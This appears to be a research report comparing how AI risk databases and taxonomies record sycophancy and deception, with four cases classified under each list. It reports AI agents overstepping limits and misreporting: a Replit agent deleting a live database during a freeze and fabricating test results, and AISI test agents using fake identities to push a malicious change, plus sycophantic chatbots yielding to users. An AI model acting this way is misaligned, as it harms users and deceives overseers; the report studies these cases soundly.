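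The jailbreak reports are also easier to act on. Many are Measurements that cover several models, and each describes a specific tactic that a developer can test and defend against. A sycophancy report would have to define the ordinary questions it used and explain why the answers were too agreeable.

These counts will be well out of date by now, so a filer should repeat the search before claiming that AVID has no sycophancy records.

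### What garak and Inspect AI have brought in

The tool garak tests a model by sending it sets of prompts, called probes, that each target one weakness, and checking the replies with programs called detectors. AVID's *garak* explains that each probe can carry AVID codes as tags, and that AVID can turn a scan's log into one or more reports. The label on the Kimi record matches the tag in garak's code, so the category seems to have come from whoever wrote the probe.

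Garak probes would be a convenient way to get behavioral tendencies into AVID. A developer could write a probe for sycophancy, tag it once and run it on many models, and every scan could become a report with the same label. But if the tag were poorly chosen, all of those reports would repeat it.

The FalseAssertion probe in garak presents a model with false claims and checks whether the model refutes or contradicts them, or gives a safety message. The tool's documentation treats going along with a false claim as a type of hallucination. It can also be sycophancy, if the model agrees with a claim it would otherwise reject. The probe can't distinguish the two because it doesn't first check what the model says without the false claim.

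AVID has results from this probe for six models. The results for Kimi K2, Mistral Small and Liquid AI's LFM2 show how much the pass rate depends on the detector. The figures are the percentages of 150 replies that passed.

| Model | Main detector | Contradiction detector | Keyword detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 75.3% | 46.0% | 44.7% |
| Mistral Small | 82.0% | 36.7% | 81.3% |
| LFM2 | 64.7% | 22.0% | 51.3% |

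Kimi K2 failed to refute the claim in about a quarter of its replies, according to garak's main detector. In AVID's records, Mistral Small did better than Kimi K2 on that detector but worse on the one that looks for contradictions, and LFM2 scored below Mistral Small on all three detectors. Anyone who quotes one of these rates should name the detector and read some of the replies to see which detector was right.

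Each record also includes a fourth detector, which all three models almost always failed. It looks for a safety message, but a model that corrects the false claim doesn't need to give one. A reader who saw only Kimi's score of 0.7% on this detector could wrongly conclude that the model accepts almost every false claim.

Some of the other scans provide much weaker evidence. AVID reports that Mistral Small scored 100% on a probe for misleading health information, a plausible result of sycophancy, but the test consisted of a single reply. A model that gave misleading advice a quarter of the time would pass such a test 75% of the time. The record has the same blue dot as one in which AVID reports that Kimi K2 passed all 100 trials on impossible questions about flight routes. The label "Measurement" shows that a report has a number, but not how many replies the number is based on.

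Thirty of the database's reports come from Inspect AI, a framework for evaluating models. The 23 from 2025 cover misuse and security, such as whether a model helps with harmful tasks, has dangerous knowledge of biology or resists prompt injection. The seven from 2026 use BBQ and BOLD, two social bias benchmarks.

AVID's imported reports already include measurements of bias, which is a behavioral tendency like sycophancy, and the format does not exclude sycophancy. As of March, however, no imported report measured sycophancy by name or tested whether a model lies about what it has done. A team that evaluated either behavior in Inspect AI could submit its results through the same connector.

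AVID also has a tool that takes the web address of a published finding and drafts a report from it, filling in the long form that early submitters disliked. It could turn Anthropic's study of personal guidance into a draft in minutes. The filer would still have to check the tool's choice of category, since the obvious one, Accuracy, would leave out the unearned praise that Anthropic's classifier was partly meant to detect.

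### Promptfoo's catalog

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, runs the *Language Model Security Database*, which does list sycophancy by name. The database had 985 findings on September 9, 2026, drawn largely from research papers. Promptfoo's *Clinical LLM Sycophancy* describes models acting as emergency doctors that gave in when simulated patients pressed them for unnecessary scans or drugs.

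Promptfoo calls this a "critical vulnerability", but the entry's severity field reads "Not rated by this catalog". In security, "critical" usually means the highest CVSS rating, so a reader could easily mistake the description for a score. According to the entry, its findings come from the paper and no independent reproduction is documented. The entry's number, LMVD-8188da95, is an internal identifier, not a CVE.

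The entry makes sycophancy look like a security problem by treating the patient as an attacker. It refers to "adversarial persuasion" and describes patients as using social engineering to get around the model's safety training. That description fits someone trying to obtain opioids, but it is strange for a frightened person with a headache who begs for a brain scan, since that person would receive the unnecessary radiation.

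AVID would probably classify the same results as a Measurement under Performance. They would have no natural severity score there either, so AVID and Promptfoo's catalog differ more in how they label the finding than in how readers can use it. Promptfoo's entry is much easier to find, though, because its title describes what the model did.

Promptfoo's labels can fit as poorly as AVID's when a finding involves no attack. One entry describes safety training that makes models refuse harmless requests, and Promptfoo tags it "jailbreak" as well as "reliability". A search for jailbreaks would therefore also return a finding about overcautious models. The catalog is useful for finding research on sycophancy, but anyone who needs evidence should cite the original study, because an entry is only Promptfoo's summary of it.

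## Incident databases and the risk categories used to label them

AVID can include a measured sycophancy rate even if no specific person is known to have been harmed. Incident databases are organized around cases of harm, so they help readers find people who have suffered from a chatbot's flattery or lies, but they are poorly suited to recording how often a model behaves that way.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both define an incident by harm, but they apply very different standards. The AI Incident Database lists a typical study of flattery as an "issue", a lesser kind of entry, while the OECD's monitor often counts such a study as proof of harm. The AI Incident Database labels its incidents using outside taxonomies, and most of those labels describe the harm or its suspected cause.

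### What the AI Incident Database accepts

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated. Version 2 of their guide, dated October 1, 2026, gives editors five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is there an identifiable AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
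4. Is there harm or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Anthropic's finding of a 25% sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships fails the first and fourth questions. Atherton and McGregor treat a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. They also normally exclude benchmark failures that occur only in testing, which rules out a lot of laboratory evidence of deception, such as OpenAI's test with the missing chart images.

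The threshold for harm is fairly low. Psychological harm, financial loss and damage to a reputation all count, and a wrongly suspended account may be enough, but ordinary inconvenience is not. For chatbots, editors look for signs such as a person relying on a reply, psychological injury or "repeated harmful interaction". The last would apply to a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusions for weeks.

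The third question editors ask is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The model doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. This is harder to answer for sycophancy than for deception. If a model falsely says it is working on a task in the background and the user misses a deadline as a result, the link is clear. But a sycophantic model agrees with what the user already thinks, so an editor could reasonably suspect that the café owner would have taken out the loan anyway. The filer would need evidence that the owner was hesitating, such as a message asking whether to wait a year.

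Near harm requires something outside the system to have prevented the damage. In one of the guide's examples, a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. Similarly, it would probably be near harm if a bank employee noticed that the café budget left out rent and talked the owner out of the loan. It usually wouldn't be near harm if the chatbot's own safety filter had replaced the praise with a warning, because a built-in safeguard would have worked. Near misses seem to be uncommon in the AI Incident Database. In an older set of its labels, 15 of 100 incidents were near misses, 41 were cases in which harm occurred, and 44 were unclear.

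The AI Incident Database is stricter about what counts as harm than about proof, because it records public allegations and doesn't rule on them. Its *Incident 1569* is based on a legal complaint about GPT-4o, which alleges that the chatbot validated a man's belief that he was Jesus and failed to redirect him when he expressed suicidal intent. He later overdosed, in March 2025, and survived. This evidence became public more than 15 months later, with the complaint in July 2026.

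### Issues and variants

A measured tendency can still enter the database as an issue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this type of entry after a backlog built up of reports that described risks but no harmful event. In one, researchers fooled an image classifier by altering street signs. Nobody had used the trick to cause a crash, so it wasn't an incident. The paper compares such risks to vulnerabilities in computer security.

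"Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants" defines an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". This includes undetected harm, which is useful for sycophancy because users often don't notice it. Someone who has measured a model's sycophancy rate can therefore choose "Issue" as the report type without claiming to have found anyone it harmed.

However, issue reports are less prominent than incidents. They have no incident numbers or editors' summaries, and the published label counts cover only incidents. A search for earlier evidence of sycophancy should therefore include issues as well.

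The database also has a category for repeated failures, called variants, which are separate incidents that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If one sycophantic model hurt several people in much the same way, an editor could group the later cases as variants of the first. This is the closest the database comes to recording a tendency through incidents, but it doesn't produce a rate, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts as safety rates.

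Some harms may never produce a single incident clear enough to record. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that many effects of AI don't occur as discrete events, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The effect Cheng and colleagues found is also of this kind. A person who becomes slightly less willing to apologize after each conversation with a chatbot could lose a friend without any single reply having caused it.

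### How the OECD monitor decides

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident more broadly, as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. A hazard is the same, except that the harm hasn't happened but plausibly could.

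On a plain reading, a measured tendency that has not harmed anyone is a hazard, because it could count as a "circumstance", though not an event, and could plausibly lead to harm.

In practice, language models classify which news events count as AI incidents or hazards. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out AI stories that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

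The OECD is still developing an open submission process for its incident monitor, so for now the monitor includes a finding only if a news outlet reports it.

At least six of the OECD monitor's entries from March and April 2026 are about studies of chatbots that flatter or validate people. Two have "sycophancy" in their titles: OECD's *AI Sycophancy and Rising Vulnerabilities Lead to Social and Cybersecurity Harms* (2026) and OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026). Some of the six may cover the same event, since the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to misclassify later ones as a separate event.

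Each entry includes an explanation of its classification, but some explanations don't clearly separate harm from risk. OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Advice Due to Excessive Flattery, Study Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford-led study of 11 chatbots, apparently the work of Cheng and colleagues. According to the entry's explanation, the chatbots' use "has directly led to harm" through advice that "can damage relationships". The first phrase matches the definition of an incident, but the second describes a hazard. Cheng and colleagues' experiments measured people's judgments and intentions, not whether their relationships were damaged.

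OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) is about researchers who tested five chatbots on simulated cases of psychosis. The monitor's explanation again refers to direct harm, although the test involved no real users.

The results also depend on how journalists report an event. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Prioritize User Satisfaction Over Truth, Leading to Systematic Misinformation* (2025) groups several articles about one study. The monitor labeled one article an incident because deceptive behavior was already occurring in deployed systems, and another a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. The hazard label fits the OECD's definition better, but the whole event would count as an incident if most of the articles had received that label.

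The classification is much more convincing when someone has been harmed. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) counts as an incident because a man's mental health suffered. The explanation for one article also records what the model did, listing hallucinations and "sycophantic behavior" as part of the cause.

OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) counts a temporary bug as an incident because the bug confused people and disrupted a service. The explanation classifies this as harm to "communities/users", but the OECD's definition mentions only communities. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude such a bug as ordinary inconvenience.

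| Evidence | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A person suffers a crisis after a chatbot validates their delusions | Incident | Incident |
| A study measures how often chatbots flatter people | Issue | Hazard by definition, but the explanations often describe actual harm |
| A chatbot fails in a simulated conversation | Issue or excluded | Hazard by definition, but at least one explanation describes actual harm |
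| A chatbot briefly sends gibberish | Normally excluded | Incident |

An "incident" label from the OECD monitor is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy has harmed someone. A filer who cites an entry should read the articles behind it and say whether they identify a victim. The OECD states that entries don't represent its official views.

### Where a record describes the behavior

The AI Incident Database sorts incidents by four main fields: the developer, the deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. None of these fields is for what the system did, which editors put in the title and in a description of about 500 characters.

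Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write descriptions for a general reader and to leave out taxonomy terms that wouldn't help that reader. This makes the records easier to read but harder to search, because an editor may well write "validated" or "reinforced" where a researcher would write "sycophancy". For example, one record in the AI Incident Database groups reports from March to June 2025 about chatbots that "allegedly reinforced delusional beliefs". Its description covers the behavior well but doesn't use the term "sycophancy". Some of the reported cases ended in psychiatric commitment, and one ended in a death.

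A search for sycophancy should therefore include words such as "validated", "reinforced", "encouraged" and "delusions". For deception, "fabricated", "falsely claimed" and "concealed" are better search terms than "deceived", which will probably return many scams in which a person used AI to fool someone else.

One of the tags for harmed parties, "epistemic integrity", could help label deception. It covers incidents that make it harder for a particular audience, institution or process to know, verify or reason from reliable information. A model that misled a company's safety auditors would arguably qualify. But Atherton and McGregor suggest the tag mainly for fake media and influence campaigns, and it would record the harm to the auditors but not whether the model caused it by lying.

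### CSET's framework: the harm

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three sets of labels that people or software have applied to its incidents. One is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET recognizes AI harm only when a case involves an AI system, someone or something that was harmed, a "harm event" or "harm issue", and a direct link between that harm and what the system did.

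The AI's behavior is essential to this definition, but CSET's labels mostly cover the kind of harm, the sector, the people and technology involved, and how much human oversight the system had. Annotators also record the basis of any differential treatment, such as race, which was a factor in 43 incidents. A harm framework can therefore record a behavioral tendency in some detail, but the published charts have nothing similar for flattery or deception.

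CSET handles tests more carefully than the OECD's monitor. Its annotators record whether an event was a test in controlled conditions, because such tests are less likely to expose people to harm. They would have marked the simulated psychosis study as a test.

CSET divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable and verifiable, like the café owner's debt. Intangible harm can't be directly observed or has no physical or material effect. Much of the harm sycophancy does to people's judgment is intangible. In the coverage test, CSET's framework is effect-only for both sycophancy and deception.

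CSET's labels are also out of date. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped before OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the many reports about chatbots and delusions. Anyone who filters the database by these labels will therefore miss the most relevant cases.

Hoffmann, also of CSET, later identified six mechanisms by which harm comes about. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting.

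Sycophancy could be an AI failure if the model isn't supposed to flatter people. It could be an integration harm if a warm manner that suits a writing assistant hurts someone in a mental health crisis. It would be harm by design only if the developer meant to cause harm. If a company knows its chatbot flatters people and keeps it that way because they come back, the harm is somewhere between intentional and unintentional. Hoffmann acknowledges that some cases involve negligence or recklessness, and treats unclear ones as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise.

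### GMF: the suspected technical cause

The second set of labels, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), describes why a system failed. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* illustrates it with a case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal was translation, its method was a neural network, and the suspected causes of its failure were limited training data and distributional bias.

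News reports rarely give the cause of a failure, so GMF lets annotators mark each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable). Annotators attach the passage that supports the label and can explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, about half of the labels were "potential".

GMF can record a suspicion without presenting it as fact, which would suit sycophancy well. Unless a developer says that its training rewarded agreement, outsiders can usually only suspect it.

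The most common failure labels don't describe sycophancy, deception or misalignment. The AI Incident Database gives these counts for known failures:

- Generalization Failure: 68 incidents
- Unsafe Exposure or Access: 47
- Lack of Transparency: 42
- Distributional Bias: 39
- Misinformation Generation Hazard: 36

Misinformation Generation Hazard is the GMF label closest to sycophancy. It could cover a false statement that pleased a user, but it would apply equally to an ordinary mistake. It also gives little information about the cause, which GMF is supposed to record.

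GMF has no fixed list of failures because Pittaras and McGregor designed it to let annotators add labels as they worked. A filer would need to search the current labels before claiming that sycophancy or misalignment isn't among them. Any such label applies to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and 15 as a potential one, since a more common label would have been in the top five.

The open design also lets annotators add missing labels. A GMF label needs only a name of about one to three words and a description of up to 30 words. "Sycophancy" would be awkward because it describes behavior, but "Approval-Biased Training" would fit GMF's purpose. An annotator could apply it as a potential cause whenever a chatbot told someone what they wanted to hear.

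### MIT's causal taxonomy and the question of intent

The third set of labels comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted by cause and by domain.

The causal taxonomy has three variables. Entity is whether an AI, a human or something else caused the risk. Intent is whether the outcome was intentional or unintentional, and timing is whether it came before or after deployment. Intent and timing can also be labeled "other".

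An outcome counts as intentional if it was expected "from pursuing a goal". The definition doesn't require consciousness or malice. It also doesn't specify whose goal it means, and the label for sycophancy depends on that. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be helpful, so from the company's point of view the flattery was unintentional. If the goal is the approval that training rewarded, flattery is the expected outcome and the label should be "intentional". The AI Incident Database gives the example of an AI "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", where the goal seems to be the programmer's.

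"Other" is the better label for most cases of sycophancy, since it covers risks whose intent isn't clearly specified. Ye and colleagues avoid assumptions about intent for a similar reason. Finding deception in OpenAI's sense doesn't establish intent either, because a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its reply doesn't show what goal the contradiction served.

The label counts suggest that this ambiguity has had practical effects. The database has MIT labels for 988 incidents:

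| Variable | Most common value | Second | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment: 958 | Pre-deployment: 22 | 8 |

Only 289 incidents have a cause other than AI, while 416 are intentional, so at least 127 must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional".

Many of the 127 incidents in the database labeled "AI" and "intentional" are probably deepfakes and scams, in which a person intended the deception and the AI produced the fake. Someone who filters by these labels to find models that deceived people on their own will probably get mostly irrelevant cases.

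According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, language models assigned the labels in a series of steps that the company Arcola AI built and runs. GMF annotators are asked to justify each label with a passage from a report, which makes GMF labels easier to check.

People filing incidents learn little about sycophancy from the timing label, because nearly every incident is post-deployment. The label records when the risk appeared, so it usually omits causes in training.

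### MIT's domains: where deception has a place

MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. As of June 2026, their definitions mention deception but not sycophancy. The AI Incident Database uses a copy with 23 subdomains, which doesn't mention sycophancy either. This copy also swaps the numbers of subdomains 4.2 and 4.3, so a report should give a subdomain's title as well as its number.

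The database lists only its five most common domains and subdomains. If each incident has one domain label and one subdomain label, subtraction gives an upper limit for the others. For example, domain 7 has 261 incidents, 253 of them in subdomain 7.3, which leaves at most eight for the domain's other subdomains.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Misaligned behavior, including deception that serves a goal | 8 at most |
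| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could cause mass harm, including deception | 8 at most |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Unreliable performance | 253 |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users who trust or depend on AI too much | 40 at most |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI that inadvertently spreads incorrect or deceptive information | 105 |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem | Personalized misinformation that matches people's existing beliefs | 4 at most |

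Subdomain 7.1 counts as a named category for deception that serves a goal. MIT's description includes AI that uses deception to seek power, to spread copies of itself or to "achieve other goals". The last phrase is broad enough to include a model that hides a failed task to get a good rating. A model that habitually overstates its confidence for no apparent purpose would be harder to place there.

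The definition of 7.1 could arguably also cover sycophancy. It includes AI that acts in conflict with its users' goals, and it lists reward hacking as one way such behavior arises. A model that learns to flatter people because they reward flattery is a fairly good example of reward hacking. But the title of 7.1 refers to an AI "pursuing its own goals", so people who think of sycophancy as a bad habit may be reluctant to use the category for it.

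Subdomain 7.2 is a worse fit for both behaviors. It covers model capabilities that could cause mass harm, and a chatbot needs no special ability to lie about working in the background.

Overreliance fits sycophancy best among the categories defined only by their effects. It covers people who trust a system too much, become emotionally dependent on it or let it weaken their social ties. This includes the increased trust that Cheng and colleagues found, which OWASP's Misinformation entry omits. But the label would also apply to someone who depended too heavily on an honest chatbot.

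The category False or misleading information (3.1) covers AI that "inadvertently" spreads false or deceptive information, so on a strict reading it excludes a model that misleads someone on purpose. The same false statement could belong in 3.1 or 7.1 depending on why the model made it, and news reports seldom contain enough evidence to establish the reason.

Subdomain 3.2 is about whole societies, but it describes people who see only what matches their beliefs, which is close to what a sycophantic chatbot offers an individual user. The match is partial because the definition is limited to misinformation.

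An incident in which a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves could also be labeled as toxic content (1.2), a category that covers harmful advice and encouragement as well as hate speech and pornography. That label wouldn't show that the chatbot had been agreeing with the user.

The labels assign 253 incidents to unreliable performance (7.3) and at most eight to 7.1, but this doesn't show that deceptive models are rare. Journalists can see that a system failed but can rarely see its goals, so a language model reading their articles will tend to choose 7.3. MIT's labels also lag behind the database and probably cover fewer than two-thirds of the incidents, since incident numbers had reached 1,569 by July 2026 or soon after. If the unlabeled incidents are mostly recent, they include many of the chatbot cases.

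### Sycophancy outside the category names

The word "sycophancy" may appear among the 1,700 risks listed under MIT's subdomains, even though no subdomain uses it, because each entry includes a quotation from its source framework. Such an entry would show that one of the 74 frameworks had identified the risk, but sycophancy still wouldn't have its own category. Incidents aren't labeled by individual risk, so a filer could quote the entry in a report but couldn't use it to retrieve incidents.

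AIR 2024, another large taxonomy, has 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The word "sycophancy" reportedly doesn't appear in any of them. This would be unsurprising, since company policies mostly restrict what customers do with a model, and sycophancy is something the model does. Before citing AIR 2024 as a list that omits sycophancy, a filer should read its categories on manipulation, misinformation and advice in case they cover it.

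## Classifying four real cases under every list

This section classifies four real cases under every list to show how their classifications of the same evidence differ. Two cases involve sycophancy and two involve deception. In each pair, one happened in ordinary use and the other in a test.

### The four cases

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable".

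The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) adds two details that affect how to classify the case. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned before the release that the update felt off, so some of OpenAI's staff knew about the sycophancy before the public did. OpenAI then went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic, so the rollback ended the event without removing the tendency.

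In the second case, *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 language models play an emergency doctor. Each model received the relevant clinical guideline in its instructions. It then talked for ten exchanges with a simulated patient who wanted something the guideline advised against: a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, antibiotics for probable viral sinusitis, or opioids for a recent back injury. The patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumor or citing supposed studies.

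In 1,425 conversations, the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini refused every request, and Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to all of them. A model's average could be misleading. GPT-5, for example, refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of those for scans. Three of the 19 models also judged the conversations by majority vote, and their verdicts on whether the doctor had given in almost always matched those of two physicians who reviewed a sample of 95.

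The third case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and other data. It also wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be reversed, which delayed the recovery. Much of this comes from Lemkin, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents it as his claim.

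*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the fourth case. AISI, which tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a software project's maintainer to approve a malicious change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

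Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

### Classifications that already exist

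The GPT-4o update doesn't seem to have its own record in the AI Incident Database. None of the incidents shown on the database's *GPT-4o* page on December 3, 2026, is about the update. Many are about people whom the chatbot allegedly harmed. The New York Times article is in the database, but editors attached it to two incidents of this kind, one of them the death of a teenager, and the update appears there only as background.

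The closest labeled record is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106*, which groups cases where chatbots allegedly reinforced delusions. Software gave it MIT's label for overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) and marked the cause as AI and unintentional. That label is a useful precedent, but it doesn't classify the update itself, because the record covers several months and includes Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT.

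OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) comes closer to describing the behavior. The monitor's explanation cites "overly validating responses" as a contributor to the harm. But the event counts as an incident because people were injured, and equally flattering replies that hurt nobody would not have qualified.

SycoEval-EM has an entry in Promptfoo's catalog, which isn't one of the lists compared here. The entry seems to be based on an older version of the paper, since it gives rates of 38.8% for scans and 25.0% for opioids.

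Besides the supply chain label in OWASP's taxonomy, the Replit case has three considerably different classifications. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, writing for OWASP, use it as their example of ASI10 Rogue Agents. In the AI Incident Database, software labeled it with MIT's subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, and marked the cause as AI and unintentional. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls it an incident caused by a malfunction and lists the harm as economic or property damage and reputational damage.

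Of these three, only the Rogue Agents label reflects the false reports. The OECD entry mentions the fake data in its title and summary, but its explanation is about the deletion. Someone who filters the AI Incident Database for subdomain 7.1, where MIT puts deception that serves a goal, won't find the Replit agent.

The AI Incident Database lists the AISI tests as *Incident 1633*, which had no taxonomy labels on September 5, 2026. Editors listed developers, maintainers and GitHub users as the harmed parties. This is consistent with the database's rule on near harm, because a person outside the system stopped the most serious attempt. The record dates the start to July 26, but AISI dates it to July 25, and a filer should use AISI's date.

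### The results

The table applies the coverage test to each case. It uses version 2026.07 of ATLAS, the LLM list of August 2026, the agentic list of December 2025, and AVID's taxonomy as of March 2026. For incident labels, it uses the first version of CSET's labels, the five most common GMF failure labels, and MIT's domains as of June 2026.

| List | GPT-4o update | SycoEval-EM | Replit agent | AISI tests |
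|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Forced: Training Data Poisoning | Forced: LLM Jailbreak | Forced: External Harms | Forced: Impersonation |
| OWASP LLM list | Effect-only: Misinformation | Effect-only: Misinformation | Effect-only: Excessive Agency and Misinformation | Effect-only: Excessive Agency |
| OWASP agentic list | Missing | Missing | Named: Rogue Agents | Named: Rogue Agents |
| AVID | Effect-only: Resilience/stability and Accuracy | Effect-only: Resilience/stability | Effect-only: Accuracy | Effect-only: Accuracy |
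| CSET | Effect-only: intangible harm | Missing | Effect-only: tangible harm | Effect-only: harm issue |
| GMF | Effect-only: Misinformation Generation Hazard | Missing | Effect-only: Misinformation Generation Hazard | Effect-only: Misinformation Generation Hazard |
| MIT | Effect-only: 5.1 | Effect-only: 7.3 | Effect-only: 7.3 | Named: 7.1 |

Of the 28 results, three are named categories, 17 are effect-only, four are forced fits and four are missing. All three named categories are for deception by agents. Neither sycophancy case has a named category on any list.

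Someone else could reasonably classify the cases differently and change a few of these results, but probably not the overall pattern. The GMF row is the least certain because annotators can add labels, and a less common label might fit better.

### The words that decide each result

In ATLAS, Training Data Poisoning would fit the GPT-4o update only if adversaries had manipulated the users' ratings, and there is no sign of that. For the Replit case, the closest entry is External Harms, which requires adversaries who abuse their access to a victim's system. Lemkin was using the tool himself, and nobody else was involved.

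The AISI tests are the hardest case for ATLAS. From the maintainer's point of view, this was an attack in which someone with a false identity was pushing a malicious change. The right defense was the same whether the attacker was a person or a model, so the maintainer could use the Impersonation entry to plan defenses.

AISI could not easily use the same entry to record what it learned about Mythos 5. MITRE (2026) has added ways for the community to submit case studies to ATLAS, but the existing case studies name an actor. Naming AISI would make the record look like an authorized exercise, although nobody authorized these actions, while naming the model would call it an "adversary", which the ATLAS definitions hardly support.

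The misinformation entry in OWASP's LLM list covers only incorrect or misleading information, so it fits only part of the GPT-4o case. The New York Times reports that a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and that the chatbot replied that it "has potential", a claim that would be hard to disprove.

The Replit case falls under two entries in the LLM list. The deletion is Excessive Agency because an agent with too much access took a damaging action. The false claim that the data was permanently lost is Misinformation, and it caused harm by delaying the recovery. Neither entry records that the same agent caused the damage and then misreported it.

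Excessive Agency also covers the AISI tests, where the agents had open internet access and used it in ways nobody intended. Some experts would say this explains most of what happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

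Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo Research, puts more weight on the agents' behavior. They repeatedly chose useful routes that their operators had not authorized, and models from several developers have behaved similarly. AISI's evidence partly supports both views. AISI's setup clearly made the behavior more likely, but in some runs agents broke the intended limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A record that mentioned only Excessive Agency would omit this detail about those runs.

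The agentic list can cover both the Replit agent and the agents in AISI's tests under ASI10, which applies to agents that depart from their "intended function or authorized scope" and act deceptively.

The GPT-4o update doesn't belong on the agentic list, even though ChatGPT has a memory. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it broadly increased them. The flattery didn't depend on tools either. Peng and colleagues call each model in SycoEval-EM a "Doctor Agent", but it could only say that it would order a scan. If a hospital let such a model place orders, ASI10 would be a reasonable category, since ordering a scan against the guideline would violate the model's instructions.

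AVID's Resilience/stability code suits SycoEval-EM well. The code requires that small changes in input don't affect the output, and in SycoEval-EM's conversations the symptoms stayed the same while the patient became more insistent. The results would make a good Measurement report. The Accuracy code is adequate for the Replit agent's false claim about recovery.

Accuracy is a much weaker fit for the AISI tests. AVID defines it as performance that reflects realistic expectations, and AISI said it hadn't anticipated behavior this severe, so the definition literally applies. But readers would learn almost nothing about fake identities from the label. A stricter classifier would mark this result as missing.

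CSET's framework requires an entity that experienced harm, which rules out SycoEval-EM because its patients were simulated. GMF labels usually wouldn't apply either, because they explain the failures behind incidents, and the AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that occur only in testing. MIT's taxonomy can include the study because it was designed for risks as well as incidents. Its subdomain 7.3, which covers unreliable performance, fits a model that abandons its guideline under pressure.

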